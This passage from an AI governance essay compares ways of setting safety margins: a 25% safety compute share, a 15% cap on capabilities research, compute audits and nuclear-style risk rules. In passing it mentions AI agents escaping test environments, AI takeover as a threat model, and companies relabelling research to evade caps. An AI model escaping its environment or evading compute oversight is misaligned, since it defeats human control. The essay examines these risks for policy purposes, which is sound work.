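The 25% comes from nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25% is the midpoint. The proposal also puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, when the strongest public model scored 169. It assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. An increase from 169 to 205 is 36 points, or 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the danger by about 147. That would raise the damage to $440–880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl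 figure. ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate.

This calculation supports acting at about 205 points, but not spending 25%. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays for specific equipment, such as emergency cooling and a containment building, which engineers chose by studying how reactors fail. The percentage results from those choices, so applying it to AI leaves out the analysis that produced it. The two percentages also measure different things, since the nuclear figure is a share of construction costs and much of AI safety depends on skilled people more than on chips.

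A company could meet the target and still protect against the wrong danger. If it uses the whole 25% for filters against questions about weapons, and the harm comes from agents that escape their test environment, the compute won't prevent that harm. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That figure is close to 25%, but it is for a particular safeguard, so people can ask whether that safeguard works.

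ptd does not claim that the proposal is sufficient, but wants a concrete demand that companies might accept now and that would set a precedent for stricter measures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Meeting the demand for a quarter of that compute would take about a fourfold increase. A round number with a familiar origin may be easier to agree on, but this is a political argument for having a target and does not show how large the target should be.

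*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two earlier proposals for such shares, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of research budgets. OpenAI later said its pledge had always meant safety work across the whole company, but critics had understood it as a promise to one research team.

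Gan, an economist, estimates how giving safety research a larger share of compute might reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the reference case, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Moving some compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces the danger at every later stage.

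Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also makes AI more capable. This gives some support to a uniform rule. But the model assumes that safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so it leaves out the possibility that the share is spent on the wrong mechanism. The starting probabilities are judgments, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario.

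The AI Futures Project also uses 25% as an example of a safety minimum, but would reach it in steps, and evidence could change the figure at each one. Companies would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if they secretly spent it all on capabilities. They would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would be giving it to competitors. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much progress in capabilities, and only then raise the minimum.

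### A cap on capabilities research

Another proposal from the same group limits the share of compute that a company spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company where this share is 64%. They estimate that a 15% cap on this share from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

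A formula from Gan's model, in which the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute used for it, allows a rough check. If total compute stays the same, cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% reduces the pace to √(15/64), or 48%, of its former level. A year of research would then take about 25 months, roughly a year longer. The agreement is only approximate, because total compute is growing and the delay depends on how long the work would otherwise take.

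The cap in effect provides lead time. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up stronger controls. Their reason for the number is better than the reason for 25%, because it connects the size of the cap to a predicted slowdown. Critics can dispute that estimate, and regulators could compare it with the actual slowdown.

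The AI Futures Project had itself pointed out that constant percentages add most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, even though it is more useful later, when the danger is greater and capable models can help with safety research. This does not conflict with Gan's advice to gain safety knowledge early, since a company can do that and still save most of the slowdown for later.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the cap with a rule that lets companies use only older models, such as those at least several months old, for AI research. They consider the cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap slows research at once, and the delay on using new models has more effect over the long term.

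Any such cap depends on honest measurement. Under the proposal, companies would log every computing job, classify it, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

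Companies can also relabel research without lying outright. On the website for the cap, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, and by the square-root formula its research would be about 18% faster than the cap intends.

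### How nuclear regulators combine the two

American nuclear regulation keeps fixed requirements and uses probabilistic analysis to adjust them. A plant's licence specifies, among other things, what equipment it must have and how often staff must test it. When an operator wants to change such a requirement, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out five principles:

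- The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is requesting an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection.
- It maintains sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The operator monitors the effect of the change.

The limits on added risk depend on the increase in the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core.

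| Increase in core damage probability, per reactor per year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage probability of 3 in 100,000 a year, and its operator wants to test a pump half as often. If the change adds 0.4 in 100,000, the new total is 3.4 in 100,000, and the NRC can consider the request. Ten such changes would bring the total to 7 in 100,000, which is why the guide asks regulators to track the cumulative effect. The corresponding limits for accidents that quickly release a lot of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

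A low calculated risk is not enough for approval. If the operator wanted to remove a backup generator, and the analysis put the added risk at only 1 in 2 million, the NRC could still refuse because the plant would lose a layer of protection. The guide states that defence in depth covers unforeseen failure mechanisms, which the analysis leaves out, so the analysis cannot be the only evidence that a layer is unnecessary.

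The NRC considered a more permissive system, which could have removed any requirement not needed for adequate protection. It chose the stricter one because of the uncertainties, and because new safety issues kept appearing even in a mature industry. Engineers use analysis for the failures they can model and keep the fixed layers for the rest, which is a narrower use of a margin than applying it to everything.

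Operators who use analysis to find excessive requirements should also use it to find places where requirements are too weak. The Reactor Safety Study identified such a place when it found that small leaks mattered more than large pipe breaks.

There is still dispute over how far this approach can replace fixed rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the commission wants to remove outdated requirements and rely more on information about risk, for both new and existing reactors. Engineers have decades of operating records for existing reactors but much less evidence about new designs, so the case for keeping fixed layers is stronger for those.

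AI regulators are in an even weaker position. A related NRC guidance document applies only to changes whose safety effects engineers can model probabilistically. For most serious harms from AI, nobody has such a model. Regulators could still adopt the rule that an operator must keep independent layers of protection regardless of its own risk estimate.

### A simple trigger followed by assessment

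AI rules already combine the two approaches in another way. In Europe, models above a compute threshold need an assessment of their particular risks. Company safety frameworks use tests similarly. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes these frameworks as conditional red lines.

In the worked comparison, suppose that a trigger costs almost nothing and selects 20 of the 100 models. If those 20 include all five hazardous ones and the analysts find every hazard, analysis costs $20 million and fixes cost $50 million. The total of $70 million is less than half the cost of analysing every model. If the trigger misses one hazardous model, the total rises to $260 million, still less than the cost of the uniform margin. If it misses two, the total is $450 million.

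A regulator can protect against a poor trigger by also analysing a few of the models the trigger did not select. Suppose one hazardous model is among the remaining 80. Analysing 10 of them at random costs $10 million and has a 12.5% chance of finding it, which saves an average of about $24 million. The random checks also produce evidence about how often the trigger misses hazardous models, which regulators need when deciding whether to move it.

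### What a margin should declare

A uniform margin is easier to judge and correct if the people who set it state the hazard it covers, the evidence for its size, and the event or date that forces a review. The table applies these requirements to three of the rules above.

| Rule | Hazard covered | Evidence for the size | Reason for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of compute for safety | AI disasters in general | Nuclear plants' spending on safety | More capable models, which would raise the share |
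| 15% cap on capabilities research | AI improving faster than people can control it | An estimated delay of one year | The end of the year gained |
| NRC's limits on added risk | Damage to the reactor core | Risk analysis of the plant, tied to national safety goals | Results from monitoring, or further changes to the plant |

The statement of which hazard a margin covers should be specific enough that people can tell when the margin does not apply. "Covers improvements in prompting during the six months after a test" is specific enough, unlike "covers uncertainty". The statement should also list known dangers that the margin does not cover, so that someone else can take responsibility for them.

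The evidence for a margin's size can be weak, as long as the people who set the margin admit it. A regulator might write that it chose a factor of six because models improve about threefold in the four months between tests, and it allowed a further factor of two for errors in testing. A reader could then recalculate the margin if any of those numbers changed. If the regulator picked six without a calculation, it should say so, because a later official may otherwise treat the number as a measurement.

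The review date should depend on how fast the margin shrinks. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.8-fold a year, a compute threshold is off by a factor of two after ln 2/ln 2.8 years, or about eight months. A regulator that will tolerate a twofold error should therefore review the threshold at least every eight months. Some events should trigger an earlier review, such as an accident that the margin did not prevent, a new way of bringing out a model's abilities, or the discovery, in a random check, of a hazardous model below the threshold.

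The rule should also state what happens if the review is late. California's threshold, for example, stays in force until the legislature acts. Legislators could instead let it fall automatically at the estimated rate unless the regulator presents evidence for a different figure. Delay would then make the rule stricter, and companies that wanted a higher threshold would have a reason to supply evidence for it.
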